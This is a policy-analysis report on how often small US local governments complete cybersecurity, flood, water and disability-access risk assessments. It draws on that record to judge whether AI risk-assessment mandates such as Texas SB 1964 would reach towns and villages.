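Few local governments took the review while it was voluntary. In 2017, 129 of the 476 participants were local governments, according to the Center for Internet Security's *2017 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)*. The number more than doubled to 277 in 2018, but that was only 0.3% of the country's 91,438 local governments. But of the 669 organisations that took part in 2018, about 250, including state agencies, had done so every year since 2015.

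In 2019 the total jumped to 3,135. DHS had begun requiring recipients of two homeland-security grants, the State Homeland Security Program and the Urban Area Security Initiative, to complete the review. The Center for Internet Security's *2019 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* attributes the increase to this requirement and to the growth of MS-ISAC, which by then had more than 8,000 members.

| Round | All organisations | Local governments |
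|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 476 | 129 |
| 2018 | 669 | 277 |
| 2019 | 3,135 | – |
| 2021 | 3,267 | 2,693 |
| 2022 | 3,681 | 3,122 |
| 2023 | 4,210 | – |
| 2024 | 4,151 | 3,538 |

The grant condition was probably by far the more important of the two. Participation had grown by 41% in 2018 without any condition, and another 41% rise would have brought the 2019 total to about 940, roughly 2,200 short of the actual figure. Membership growth can't easily explain the rest, because membership more than doubled after 2019 while participation in the review rose by only a third. MS-ISAC had over 14,000 members by November 2022, according to the Center for Internet Security's *K-12 Report* (2022), and over 18,000 by 2025.

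Part of that third came from a second grant condition. Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021, and its recipients had to take the review in fiscal years 2022, 2023 and 2024. Participation rose from 3,267 organisations in the Center for Internet Security's *2021 NCSR* to 3,681 in its *2022 NCSR*, and by another 14% in 2023, according to its *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (2024). The increase of about 940 organisations over two rounds was a much smaller effect than in 2019, perhaps because many governments interested in federal security money were already taking the review. Participation fell by 59 in the 2024 round.

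### What share of local governments took part

The Center for Internet Security's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review* (2025) reports 3,538 local participants in the 2024 round. This was only 3.9% of all local governments, even though participation was at its peak and two sets of grants were tied to the review.

That denominator may be too large, because it includes 40,199 special districts, many of which presumably have no computer network of their own. Excluding them leaves 51,239 counties, municipalities, townships and school districts, and raises the share to at most 6.9%. The true figure is slightly lower because some participants were libraries and authorities.

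The 4,151 participants of all kinds equalled about 22% of the 18,574 members MS-ISAC had in September 2025. This share doesn't measure participation by the typical township. But members had at least signed up for free security help, and roughly four in five still did not complete a free two-hour form, though some may have had no grant that required it.

For AI, the share of all local governments is the most useful of the three figures, because policies that rely on local assessments assume every local government will do them. The figures probably also overstate participation by the smallest governments. The count of local participants combines villages of 300 people with counties of a million. In the 2023 round, 80% of participants had fewer than five dedicated security employees, but that group could include both a township with none and a county with four.

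### Did repeat participants improve?

Organisations that repeated the assessment reported better scores. MS-ISAC found a 6% rise among repeat participants in 2018, and the Center for Internet Security reported rises of 6% in 2022 and 4% in 2023. In the 2023 round, participants with at least two years' experience scored 23% higher than newcomers, and those with nine consecutive years scored 41% higher. An organisation starting at 3.52, the average for newcomers in 2018, would reach the recommended score of 5 in about six years at 6% a year, or about nine years at 4%.

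The improvement may be real, but these figures are weak evidence for it because participants scored themselves. Someone filling in the form for the third time knows what the answers mean and may have noticed that a written policy scores a point higher than an unwritten habit. An employee who has to report to the council may also prefer to show rising scores. Nobody checked NCSR scores the way Western Australia's auditor general checked councils' security policies.

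The comparison with newcomers has a bigger problem, because organisations chose whether to return. Those with a security officer and a supportive manager were more likely both to return and to improve, whether or not the review helped. The mix of participants also strongly affected the 2018 results. Repeat participants' scores rose that year, but the local average fell by 4%, mostly because many lower-scoring newcomers joined. A change in the questions accounted for about 1.5 points of the fall.

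The same objection applies to MS-ISAC's claims about its own services. Participants that used its monitoring scored 48% higher than those that didn't, but a government that asks for monitoring already cares about security. MS-ISAC's 2018 report also gives a 34% advantage for two different comparisons, members over non-members and members of two or more years over first-year members.

A fairer test would follow the governments that took the review in 2019 only because a grant required it and compare them with similar governments that received no grant. It would be better still if an auditor checked a sample of the answers. The published results include neither that comparison nor an audit.

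Participants rated themselves poorly on risk, a result that is more trustworthy because it ran against their interest in looking good. In 2018 local governments scored lowest on the Identify function, at 3.17. Within that function, the weakest category for states, tribes and local governments was managing risks from suppliers. Risk management strategy was also near the bottom, and risk management was still a listed weakness in the 2023 round. An AI risk assessment in a small town consists mostly of judging risk in a supplier's product, so even the governments willing to complete a security self-assessment were least prepared for the work that AI would require.

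### The condition and the review end together

DHS dropped the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review as a condition of its cybersecurity grants for fiscal 2025, according to *Fiscal Year 2025 State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program Key Changes* from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants. The review then stopped. The Center for Internet Security had run it under an agreement with DHS that expired on 30 September 2025, and it gave past participants until the following March to download their results, according to the center's *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review (NCSR)*.

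Every round after 2018 had a grant condition, so we can't tell how many governments would have continued by choice. Many did return in the voluntary years. About 415 of the 2018 participants had taken part before, and the 2017 round had only 476. But those were early volunteers, and the thousands who joined in 2019 may have felt differently about taking part.

Some grant recipients were formally required to complete the review for more than eight months after it ceased to exist. FEMA removed the requirement from other homeland-security grants, and from the cybersecurity grants of earlier years, only in a bulletin of 16 June 2026, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding*. FEMA added in the bulletin that an alternative assessment "may be required in the future", as reported in StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can't be used on 'bundled' services*.

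The Center promised its members a new self-assessment but gave no date, and it has apparently published no participation figures for one. If the new assessment is released, fewer governments will be able to take it, because most of those that had free membership have left.

### What happened when membership stopped being free

MS-ISAC had been free to its members for about two decades. In March 2025 DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut $10 million of MS-ISAC's funding, and the rest ended on 30 September. CISA described this as the planned end of an agreement and said it would support local governments directly with grants, free tools and expertise. MS-ISAC began charging in June 2025. From October, members in the lowest price tier, those with annual operating budgets under $25 million, owed $1,495 a year, $500 more than in the summer, according to the trade publication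 Cybersecurity Dive.

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day the federal money ended and 5,618 by June 2026, a fall of 70%, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Of those 5,618, 2,895 came in through fifteen states that paid for all their localities, and about 2,700 were local bodies that had joined on their own. The lowest price tier had 1,592 members, and 254 of them had a discount or paid nothing. That leaves about 1,340 bodies of that size nationwide paying the full fee.

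The $1,495 fee is 0.15% of a township's $1 million budget. A village with a $200,000 budget pays the same amount, or 0.75%, because there is no lower tier. The fee is less than the $2,000 the example town would pay its attorney for ten hours' work on one short AI assessment. A town that wouldn't pay $1,495 for alerts about criminals attacking its own network seems unlikely to voluntarily spend $2,000 to protect other people from the harm of a misread license plate.

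But price explains only part of the fall. Some of the 18,574 were probably members in name only, since a free membership gave them no financial reason to cancel. Thousands of localities had neither paid nor cancelled by June 2026, and the Center was removing them from its rolls, starting with those that used few of its services.

Timing also mattered. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) explains that the new fees arrived after some states had set their budgets, and that DHS had barred states from using cybersecurity grants to pay them. FEMA's bulletin of June 2026 let recipients buy individual services with grant money but still excluded bundled membership fees. More recently, the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announced that grants could cover membership. Many localities were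 also waiting to see whether their state would pay for them, although MS-ISAC offered refunds to any that joined first.

Few states seem to have come back once they had new budgets, which suggests that timing was not the main obstacle. Many state budgets begin on 1 July. Eleven states had statewide memberships in February 2026, according to the Center for Internet Security's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and fifteen in June. By November the number was sixteen, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). Other states may have bought the cheaper membership for state agencies alone.

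Some states left MS-ISAC for their own reasons, and their localities lost the chance of sponsored membership. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which affected nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after reviewing its programmes and deciding that membership was not an effective return on investment. Colorado and Michigan left as well. *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community* (Kizzee, 2026) cites a 2025 study which found that the services in a membership can be worth more than $200,000 to a single organisation. Kizzee is MS-ISAC's senior vice-president and has an interest in that figure, and the market price of a service is a poor guide to its value for a clerk who never uses it. Kentucky may still have been wrong about the return, since insurers look at such memberships when they decide whom to cover.

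Membership is free again in the sponsoring states, which allows a rough check on how much price matters. Tennessee, for example, offered a year's membership to every local government in the state, including unincorporated villages, according to the State of Tennessee's *Cyber Communication 2025* (2025). Fifteen states of average size would have about 27,000 local governments in total. If the 2,895 organisations are those that enrolled, about 11% had joined. Before the cuts, membership equalled about 20% of the country's local governments, although that count also included state agencies and hospitals.

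A locality has to sign up under its state's membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, and many seem not to have done so, even though it was free. The sponsoring states may not be average, and enrolment may still be growing, but a state that paid for AI assessments for its towns might well find that many don't sign up either.

### The grants in late 2026

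The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program had $1 billion over four years, with annual funding falling from $400 million in fiscal 2023 to $100 million in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog. States applied for the money and had to pass at least 80% of it to local governments, with a share for rural communities.

The states did most of the paperwork. *The Department of Homeland Security Notice of Funding Opportunity Fiscal Year 2022* (2022) required each state to have a cybersecurity plan and a planning committee with members from counties, cities and towns. It also listed the share of bodies carrying out an annual risk assessment among its measures of success. For a township that received a share of the money, the assessment duty was mainly the two-hour review, which is far less work than the disaster plans that other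 federal aid requires.

Even so, some governments could not afford the grant. States had to contribute 10% of the cost in the first year, and the required match grew each year. Gergen told StateScoop that local participation in North Dakota was very good, but that the match had made the programme untenable for many local governments. Governments with the least money to spare are the most likely to refuse a grant on those terms, and those that refuse it are not bound by its conditions.

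By August 2024 DHS had provided about $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories, or roughly $205,000 per project. GAO found that the agencies had followed the law when reviewing applications, but its audit did not cover whether the projects had improved security. In June 2026, nearly four years after the programme's launch, CISA asked for comments on a planned evaluation survey (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

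The programme expired in September 2025. The House passed a bill to fund it through 2033, but the Senate did not act on it, according to *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026). In June 2026 a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million for a single year. In November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing Congress to renew the programme, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

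States are handing out the last of the money. Washington State had about $5.35 million for its final round and received more than 200 applications, according to WaTech (2026), the state's technology agency. That is less than $27,000 per application. Local governments evidently want the grants, which is why thousands of them filled in the review. FEMA could attach a new assessment to its other homeland-security grants, but the cybersecurity programme will have no new grants unless Congress renews it.

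## How have small governments handled risk assessments for floods, water and disability access?

Small American governments have had to put other risks in writing besides computer security. Federal programmes also cover floods, storms, contaminated water and streets that wheelchair users can't use. Four of these programmes are useful comparisons for AI because the federal government used different means to get the work done. The Community Rating System offers residents cheaper flood insurance, and certain federal grants require a disaster plan. The law requires both risk assessments for water systems and access plans for disabled people, but federal officials have pressed only the water systems to comply.

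### Cheaper flood insurance

The federal government sells flood insurance only in communities that adopt and enforce minimum rules for building in flood-prone areas. Joining the programme is voluntary, and 22,745 communities had done so by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*. Communities have a strong incentive to join. *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that residents of communities outside the programme can't buy the insurance and may struggle to get federal disaster aid.

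Since 1990, FEMA's Community Rating System has rewarded communities that do more than the minimum to manage flood risk. They can earn credit for 19 activities, including public information, mapping, stricter regulations and flood warnings. FEMA approves the credits and places each community in one of ten classes. Residents of a class 10 community get no discount on their flood insurance premiums, while discounts in Arizona run from 5% to 40%, according to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System*. The office work is similar to that of writing a risk assessment, since somebody has to document what the community does about a particular risk.

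FEMA's *Community Rating System* (2021) counts 1,520 participating communities. That was about 7% of the communities in the insurance programme, but they held more than 70% of its policies.

FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Community Rating System (CRS)* (2012) reports that 133 of the 2,438 insured communities in Arkansas, Louisiana, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas took part in the CRS in May 2012. The participating communities had an average of about 5,900 policies each, compared with about 180 in communities that stayed out.

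How much the discount saves, and for whom, probably explains much of this. The insurance programme now collects roughly $1,000 per policy a year, including fees, so a 5% discount saves each household about $50. That adds up to about $9,000 a year in a community with 180 policies and nearly $300,000 in one with 5,900. In either case, the town's staff do the work and its budget gains nothing. By contrast, about fifteen times as many communities have joined the basic insurance programme, which residents need if they want federal cover.

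Most participants also stopped at a modest level. In 2012, 56% of participants nationally were in the two lowest classes that earn a discount, and fewer than 1% were in the top four, according to FEMA. Still, the programme seems to do some good. Research cited by the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a think tank, found that participation reduced flood damage by almost 6% in class 5 communities in some Gulf Coast states.

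### Disaster plans as the price of grants

The Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000 made a FEMA-approved hazard mitigation plan a condition of certain federal grants, according to NVCOG, a council of governments in Connecticut. The plan, which lasts five years, has to assess the hazards a community faces, set out projects to reduce them, and describe who took part and how the government will keep the plan up to date. Special districts need a plan too, and the grants can cover 75% to 90% of a project's cost, according to NAEFO's *Does your community have a FEMA-approved hazard mitigation plan?*, written for emergency and fire officials. A township with a $1 million budget could consider a $1 million drainage project only with such a grant.

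FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Plan Status* reports that in March 2024, over 25,200 local governments had plans that FEMA had approved or would approve once adopted. Nearly 84.5% of the population lived in places with a current plan, up from about 81% on FEMA's page in early 2017. If all 25,200 were counties, municipalities and townships, they would be 65% of the country's general-purpose governments, but the count presumably includes some special districts, so the true share is lower.

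FEMA doesn't split the count by size, but most of the 25,200 must be smaller places, townships or special districts, because the United States has only about 7,700 counties and incorporated places with more than 5,000 residents. No other voluntary programme described so far has reached so many small governments. The grants are large and go to the government that has the plan, which gives it a much stronger reason to do the paperwork than a $50 saving for someone else.

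Several governments can also share a plan, which reduces the work for each. A township may only have to attend meetings, supply local details and vote to adopt the plan.

A reviewer then reads the plan before the government receives any money. The Town of Littleton (2025) in Massachusetts published its plan's checklist, which lists each federal requirement, the pages that address it, and whether the plan meets it. A reviewer can use the checklist to send back a plan that leaves out a requirement, but not to tell whether the town will carry out its projects. FEMA keeps only each plan's status, not a copy, so anyone who wants to compare the plans' quality has to collect them from each government.

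### Water systems and the 98%

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 applies to community water systems, public or private, that serve more than 3,300 people. Each system must assess its risks from natural hazards and deliberate attacks, including attacks on its computers, and write an emergency response plan based on the assessment. Every five years, it must repeat the process and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done both, but it doesn't have to submit the assessment. If the example town of 4,000 people runs its own water supply, it is just large enough for the law to apply.

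The agency's internal watchdog examined the first round. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022) gives these figures for the risk assessments:

| People served | Systems | Missed the deadline | Still missing on 31 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 547 | 8.6% | None |
| 50,000–99,999 | 619 | 7.9% | None |
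| 3,301–49,999 | 8,984 | 20.9% | 11.5% |

Small water systems were more than twice as likely to be late with their risk assessments, and the late ones tended to serve poorer communities. Some of their managers hadn't heard of the law. Others couldn't afford the contractors that larger systems hired, and Congress had put no money into the grant programme meant to help. Results also varied widely between states. More than half of Arkansas's small systems missed the deadline, while all of Maine's met it. The law was the same in both states, so local help and outreach may account for some of the difference, though the inspector general didn't test that.

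Most of the late systems eventually certified, bringing the total to about 98% of covered systems, according to EPA's *What's Going On?*, a bulletin for the water sector. EPA achieved this with very little punishment of small systems. Some of its regional offices sent formal orders to medium and large systems, but an enforcement manager told the inspector general that doing the same to the many late small ones wasn't practical. Instead, EPA staff tracked which systems had not certified, telephoned them and directed them to free templates and to organisations that could help. Staff first had to find many of the right contact details because EPA's records were out of date.

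The 98% figure excludes most of the country's water systems. About 81% of the nearly 49,500 community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), and for them the assessment is voluntary. EPA encourages these systems to do one and offers their staff continuing education credits. The programme with the highest uptake of the four therefore exempts the smallest bodies.

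### What inspectors found behind the certificates

In 2022 the inspector general called the quality of the water assessments "unknown" because EPA hadn't reviewed them. More than 70% of the systems EPA had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the law, according to its *Enforcement Alert* (2024). Some assessments and plans lacked whole sections. Inspectors also found systems that had never changed their default passwords or that still let former employees log in.

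If the inspected systems were typical, fewer than a third of the certified systems had met the law's basic requirements. The inspected systems may well have been worse than typical, since inspectors have reason to visit the systems that worry them, and the alert was meant to alarm its readers. But even a much lower rate of violations would mean that many systems had certified compliance without achieving it, although they risked prosecution for knowingly making a false statement.

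A water system is unlikely to be inspected. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 179 compliance checks in fiscal 2025 that covered the assessment duty. In April 2024, EPA notified about 9,930 systems that they would have to certify in the second round, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Accepting Certifications for AWIA Section 2013 2025-2026 Submission Cycle* (2024). At 179 checks a year, checking each of them once would take about 55 years.

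The inspector general recommended that EPA read a sample of the assessments. EPA disagreed, arguing that this could expose the systems' weaknesses, and offered to have inspectors read them on site instead. EPA's concern is fair, because a central collection of assessments would help an attacker choose targets. It has become more pressing since July 2026, when hackers reportedly attacked water utilities in at least seven states, according to the Congressional Research Service.

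Small water systems had to certify their second risk assessments by 30 June 2026 and have until 31 December to certify their emergency plans. EPA now publishes a list of every covered system and updates each system's certification status as certificates come in. In the first round, there was no public record of which systems had failed to certify.

### Disability access, a duty with few inspectors

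The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires every local government to carry out a self-evaluation to find whatever prevents disabled people from using its services. A government with 50 or more employees must also write a transition plan that lists physical barriers, such as missing kerb ramps, and how and when it will remove them. Like an AI risk assessment, these documents describe how a government's own practices and facilities can harm or exclude people.

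Three decades later, the national study *Are communities in the United States planning for pedestrians with disabilities?* (Eisenberg, Heider and colleagues, 2020) looked for the transition plans of 401 local governments and found plans for 54, or 13%. Only seven governments, fewer than 2% of the sample, had plans that met all the minimum criteria.

The share is higher when governments report on themselves. Eisenberg and other researchers analysed a nationally representative survey from 2021 in which 34% of municipalities reported having a transition plan and another 17% reported developing or updating one. Some of the gap between 13% and 34% may come from plans that exist but that people outside the government can't find, and the samples also differed. Plans were rarer in places with fewer than 2,500 residents, but many of those places have too few employees to need one.

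The Chicago region has the most detailed local figures. In 2014 the state transport department reminded agencies that received federal transport money, by letter, of their duty to have a disability access plan, according to the Metropolitan Planning Council, a Chicago nonprofit. In 2020, 22 of the region's 204 municipalities with more than 50 employees had a plan, according to the Great Lakes ADA Center. None of the 22 plans met all five requirements, and many gave few details of how the municipality would carry out the plan, Streetsblog Chicago reported in 2021.

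A later count also covered smaller places. CMAP's *2024 northeastern Illinois accessibility compliance snapshot* (2024) reported that 14% of the region's 284 municipalities had a self-evaluation, which the law requires of all of them. CMAP, the regional planning agency, also searched websites and used a state survey, but only 189 municipalities answered its emails and calls. Even if all of the roughly 40 municipalities with a self-evaluation were among the 189, they would make up 21% of those that answered.

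Being large didn't guarantee that a municipality had a transition plan either. The municipalities with plans had 1.4 million residents in total, so the city of Chicago, which has about 2.7 million, can't have been one of them.

A government that skips its disability access assessment mainly risks a lawsuit. *A Tale of 12 Cities* (Frake, 2023) cites recent cases over streets and pavements in Chicago and Philadelphia. Lawyers are less likely to sue a village of 400. Some states also withhold transport money until a transition plan is complete, according to American City & County's *Key considerations for local governments seeking compliance*. This gives governments some of the same financial incentive that disaster grants do.

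Greater need for transition plans doesn't seem to make local governments more likely to adopt them. The Metropolitan Planning Council's *Chicago region missing the mark on sidewalk accessibility planning* found that municipalities with a higher share of disabled residents were less likely to have a plan, and those that had one tended to have a worse one. In the national survey, places with more disabled residents were more often working on a plan but were no more likely to have adopted one.

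### The four compared

| Programme | What a government gains | What happens if it does nothing | Uptake | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Rating System | Cheaper insurance for its residents | Residents pay the full premium | 7% of insured communities, with over 70% of policies (2021) | FEMA approves the credits; 56% of participants in the two lowest discount classes (2012) |
| Hazard mitigation plan | Grants for 75–90% of a project | It can't get those grants | Over 25,200 governments, at most 65% of general-purpose ones (2024) | A reviewer checks every required element before approval |
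| Water risk assessment | No direct reward | Reminders, possible orders, rare inspections | 79% of small covered systems on time, 98% of all covered systems in the end | Over 70% of inspected systems in violation (2023–24) |
| Disability-access plan | Transport money in some places | A possible lawsuit | 13% with a plan researchers could find, 34% by their own account | 7 of 54 plans met all the minimum criteria |

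The four programmes cover different governments and risks, so the table isn't a controlled comparison. The sharpest contrast is between the two legal duties. The 98% for water and the 34% for disability access are both self-reported, so they are roughly comparable, and the disability law is 28 years older. The exemption for small water systems explains part of the gap, but the disability law also excuses small governments from writing transition plans. Probably more important, EPA had a list of who owed an assessment, a deadline for each, and staff who telephoned those that were late. No federal agency does that for transition plans. Follow-up also mattered a great deal for the British and Californian AI registers.

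But reminders were more reliable at getting governments to produce certificates than at getting them to do sound assessments. Of the four, only the disaster plans routinely go to a reviewer who can reject a complete document before the government gets what it wants.

### How far this carries over to AI

A voluntary AI assessment has none of the features that raised uptake in these programmes. Towns get no grant or discount for completing one, and nobody telephones them about it. That would put it near the bottom of the table, with the Community Rating System, which reached 7% of communities, and disability-access transition plans, which researchers could find for 13%. Judging by the Community Rating System, larger places would be the most likely to volunteer.

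The older programmes had an easier task in three ways. People in a river town know what a flood does, and FEMA supplies the maps, while a clerk may not know that the town's hiring software ranks applicants. Help was also easier to find. Water systems could hire contractors who knew the work or ask their state's rural water association, and EPA had written a checklist for small systems. A town that wants its licence plate readers examined has no such established trade to call on. The benefits are also more visible. Residents can see a new drain or a kerb ramp, but they don't notice when an officer avoids a mistaken traffic stop by checking the photograph.

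AI risk assessments are easier in some ways. A disability-access transition plan commits a town to years of construction, and an official may hesitate to sign a list of everything the town hasn't fixed. A town can often address a risky AI system by adopting a rule, such as requiring police to confirm an alert before stopping a car, or by switching off a feature. EPA's objection to outside review of water assessments is also weaker for AI, because an account of how police use plate readers would help an attacker much less than a list of a waterworks' weak points. However, the five-year cycle used for water assessments would be far too slow for software.

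Familiarity probably matters less than who bears the harm. A kerb without a ramp is a familiar problem, and advice on fixing it is easy to get, but the people it shuts out rarely run the town. Floods and bad water reach council members' own houses. People harmed by AI, such as a driver stopped over a misread number plate or an applicant whom software ranked last, also rarely run the town, so the disability-access record is probably the closest of the four to what small governments would do about AI if left alone.

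## Do state mandates reach the smallest governments?

American state legislatures can require every township to examine its AI, because local governments get their powers from the state. Several states already have such requirements for computer security, and Texas has begun to introduce them for AI. But local clerks still have to learn of a requirement, and someone has to check whether they comply.

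### How policies spread

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to others policy diffusion, and usually distinguish four ways it happens. In learning, a town looks at a policy's results elsewhere and adopts it if they were good. In imitation, a town copies a bigger or more admired neighbour without studying the results. In competition, a town acts so that it doesn't lose shoppers, residents or employers to nearby towns. In compulsion, a higher government orders the town to act or makes funding depend on it.

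Charles Shipan and Craig Volden's *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008) tracked anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence that the rules spread through learning, economic competition, imitation and compulsion. The smaller cities were less able to learn from others, more exposed to economic competition and more likely to imitate larger cities. Compulsion mostly held cities back, because some state laws stopped them from writing their own rules.

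Even the smallest of those cities had tens of thousands of residents. If learning already weakens at that size, it is probably very weak in a township with a part-time clerk. Jack Walker found in 1969 that larger and wealthier states similarly tended to adopt new programmes sooner.

Competition can't do much to spread AI assessments, since employers don't choose a town because it assessed its plate readers. Imitation works better for documents than for practices, because a town can copy a neighbour's AI use policy but not an assessment of how its own officers respond to alerts. For the smallest governments that leaves compulsion, which has worked for some kinds of paperwork. In *Making Governments Plan* (1997), Raymond Burby, Peter May and colleagues found that land-use plans were better in states that required them than in states that didn't.

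### Florida's attestation form

Florida's Local Government Cybersecurity Act of 2022 requires every county and municipality to adopt security standards consistent with good practice, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Counties with at least 75,000 people and municipalities with at least 25,000 had until January 2024, and smaller ones had until January 2025. The act also requires security training for new staff within 30 days of being hired and yearly after that. It doesn't cover school districts or special districts.

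Each government reports its compliance on the Florida Digital Service's *Local Governance Cybersecurity Standards Attestation Form*. Whoever fills it in names the standards, gives a contact and ticks a box, without having to attach any documents. The act sets no deadline for sending the form beyond "as soon as possible". The Okaloosa County Department of Inspector General's *Information Technology Cybersecurity Audit* (2025) notes that the legislature provided no penalty for non-compliance.

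Roughly 480 counties and municipalities must send the state this form, and there seems to be no public count of how many have. The best substitute is the Broward Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Cybersecurity Compliance Review* (2024). In May 2024 the office wrote to Broward County and its 22 municipalities with at least 25,000 people to ask for proof that they had met the January deadline.

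Eighteen of the 23 had adopted standards on time, but only 15 of the 23 (65%) had certified this to the state before the inspector general's letters arrived. After the letters, three cities apparently adopted standards and six sent in their forms. By the end of the review, about two months after the letters, all 23 had either certified or produced their standards, which the act alone had not achieved in nearly two years.

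Miramar, one of the late cities, had told the state on its form that it planned to adopt standards on 1 March 2024, and nothing suggests that the state followed up when the date passed. Twenty-six days after the inspector general's first request, the city commission passed a resolution adopting the whole NIST framework as Miramar's standards. A city can pass such a resolution without changing its security practices, and the inspector general did not examine whether any city's standards met the act's requirements.

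Okaloosa's auditors did check policies against the NIST framework, but only for one office, the county's clerk of court. The clerk attested in May 2024 that the office had adopted standards as of that January. The auditors found that its policies matched the framework only after the office added an incident response policy on 29 August 2025, more than 15 months after the attestation. The clerk may have believed that the older policies were enough, and the office could not have learned from the form that they weren't.

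Training completion was uneven too. While 99% of the clerk's staff completed the yearly training, 91% of new employees finished the policy training on time, 82% the general security course, and 27% the course on handling criminal justice data. In some cases the IT department hadn't enrolled them within the 30 days. After the audit, managers introduced monthly compliance reports and said they would lock the accounts of staff who missed the training. The clerk's office changed its practice because the auditors asked it to, even though they work for the clerk.

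Neither review covers the smallest places. Broward's inspector general planned to check the county's nine municipalities with fewer than 25,000 people after their 2025 deadline, but doesn't seem to have published the result. The nearest evidence is from before the deadline and concerns Highland Beach, a town in neighbouring Palm Beach County with a little over 4,000 residents, about as many as the example town. The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General's *Town of Highland Beach* (2022) reports that the town had processes for preventing, detecting and responding to intrusions, but lacked sufficient written guidance, including on incident response. The worry with an attestation scheme is the opposite, that a town will have the paperwork without the practice. Highland Beach is wealthy, however, and can pay for good IT support.

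If about two-thirds of Broward's larger cities certified without prompting, half would be a fair guess for Florida's small towns by their own deadline. Certifying only takes a form that can be filled out in a few minutes, so the share with standards an auditor would accept is probably well below half.

The Florida Auditor General already reviews local governments' audit reports and could use them to check for security standards. In a recent round, it reviewed 1,733 local governments' reports for completeness and noted 65 governments that had filed late, including 16 municipalities. Adding a question about security standards to the yearly audits would cost little compared with a new inspection programme, and an accountant could at least confirm that the standards exist.

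### Training and grant money in Texas

Texas took a narrower approach in 2019 and required yearly security training. The requirement covers local employees and elected officials who use a computer for at least a quarter of their work. The state's IT department, the Texas Department of Information Resources (2023), requires a certification from each local government by 31 August. Employees can report their own completion through a state app, and their local government then reports for all of them. The form lets a government state what percentage of its employees finished (Public.Law, *Tex. Gov't Code Section 2054.5191*), which is more informative than Florida's tick box.

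Oversight of the training is still limited. The Texas Association of Counties supplies a free course, but its *Annual Cybersecurity Compliance Training* warns counties that the association doesn't monitor, enforce or report completion. State law also directs counties to require periodic audits of the training, according to *Cybersecurity Training* in County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, but counties must arrange the audits themselves.

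Texas, unlike Florida, ties grant money to the training requirement. Since September 2021, a county applying for certain grants from the governor's office has had to certify in writing that it completed the training. According to County Progress, a local government that wins a grant without completing it must repay the money and can't apply again for two years. That penalty probably works well on a county that applies every year for a new patrol car, but it has no effect on a village that has never applied for a state grant. Nobody seems to publish how many governments certify or how many have had to repay.

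### Ohio and Maryland

Ohio's law extends to smaller governments. The state's 2025 budget act requires every political subdivision, including townships and villages, to adopt a security programme consistent with good practice, such as the NIST framework. The state auditor gave counties and cities until January 2026 and everyone else until July 2026. Ohio has 88 counties, about 1,300 townships and more than 900 cities and villages, so most of the governments with the July deadline are very small.

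Ohio's state auditor already examines local governments at least once every two years and can ask to see their security programmes. Florida and Texas have no equivalent regular check on security. No count of adopters seems to be public yet, and an auditor trained in accounts will probably check only that the document exists. Still, Ohio is the most likely of the four states to find out whether its smallest governments complied.

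Maryland chose to regulate fewer bodies. Its Local Cybersecurity Support Act of 2022 required county governments, school systems and health departments to write or update a security response plan and complete a preparedness assessment. Maryland has 23 counties and the city of Baltimore, so the law covers about 72 bodies. Here too there seems to be no public count of how many complied. The state left out its small municipalities, much as the federal water law exempts the smallest systems.

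### What Texas requires for AI

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* took effect in September 2025 after passing the Senate unanimously and the House 104 to 6. It is the most ambitious of these laws because it applies a version of NIST's AI RMF to every local government in a large state. The Department of Information Resources (DIR) writes a code of ethics for all government AI and minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, and local governments must adopt both. But the law requires much more of state agencies than of local governments.

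| Duty under SB 1964 | State agencies | Local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the code of ethics | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt the minimum standards for heightened-scrutiny systems | Yes | Yes |
| Post a standard notice about certain AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state an inventory of AI systems | Yes | No |
| Review heightened-scrutiny systems | Yes, as part of a review that goes to the state | Yes, but sent only if the state asks |
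| Write an impact assessment for each heightened-scrutiny system | Yes | No |
| Report violations to the attorney general | Yes | No |

The version first introduced in the Texas Legislature would have made local governments send their reviews to DIR. The enacted law requires this only "on request". The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) gives no reason for the change, and its statement of intent still describes "a clear, enforceable framework". Texas has more than 5,000 local governments, counting school and special districts. If each had sent a review and an official had spent two hours reading it, the work would have taken about five employees working for a year, half of the ten new positions in the state's own estimate.

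The law's enforcement has a similar gap. The attorney general can sue to stop violations of the AI subchapter, which contains the duties to adopt the code and standards, but that power doesn't seem to cover the local duty to review heightened-scrutiny systems, which is in a different part of the Government Code. The law's other sanctions apply to vendors, whose contracts a state agency can cancel.

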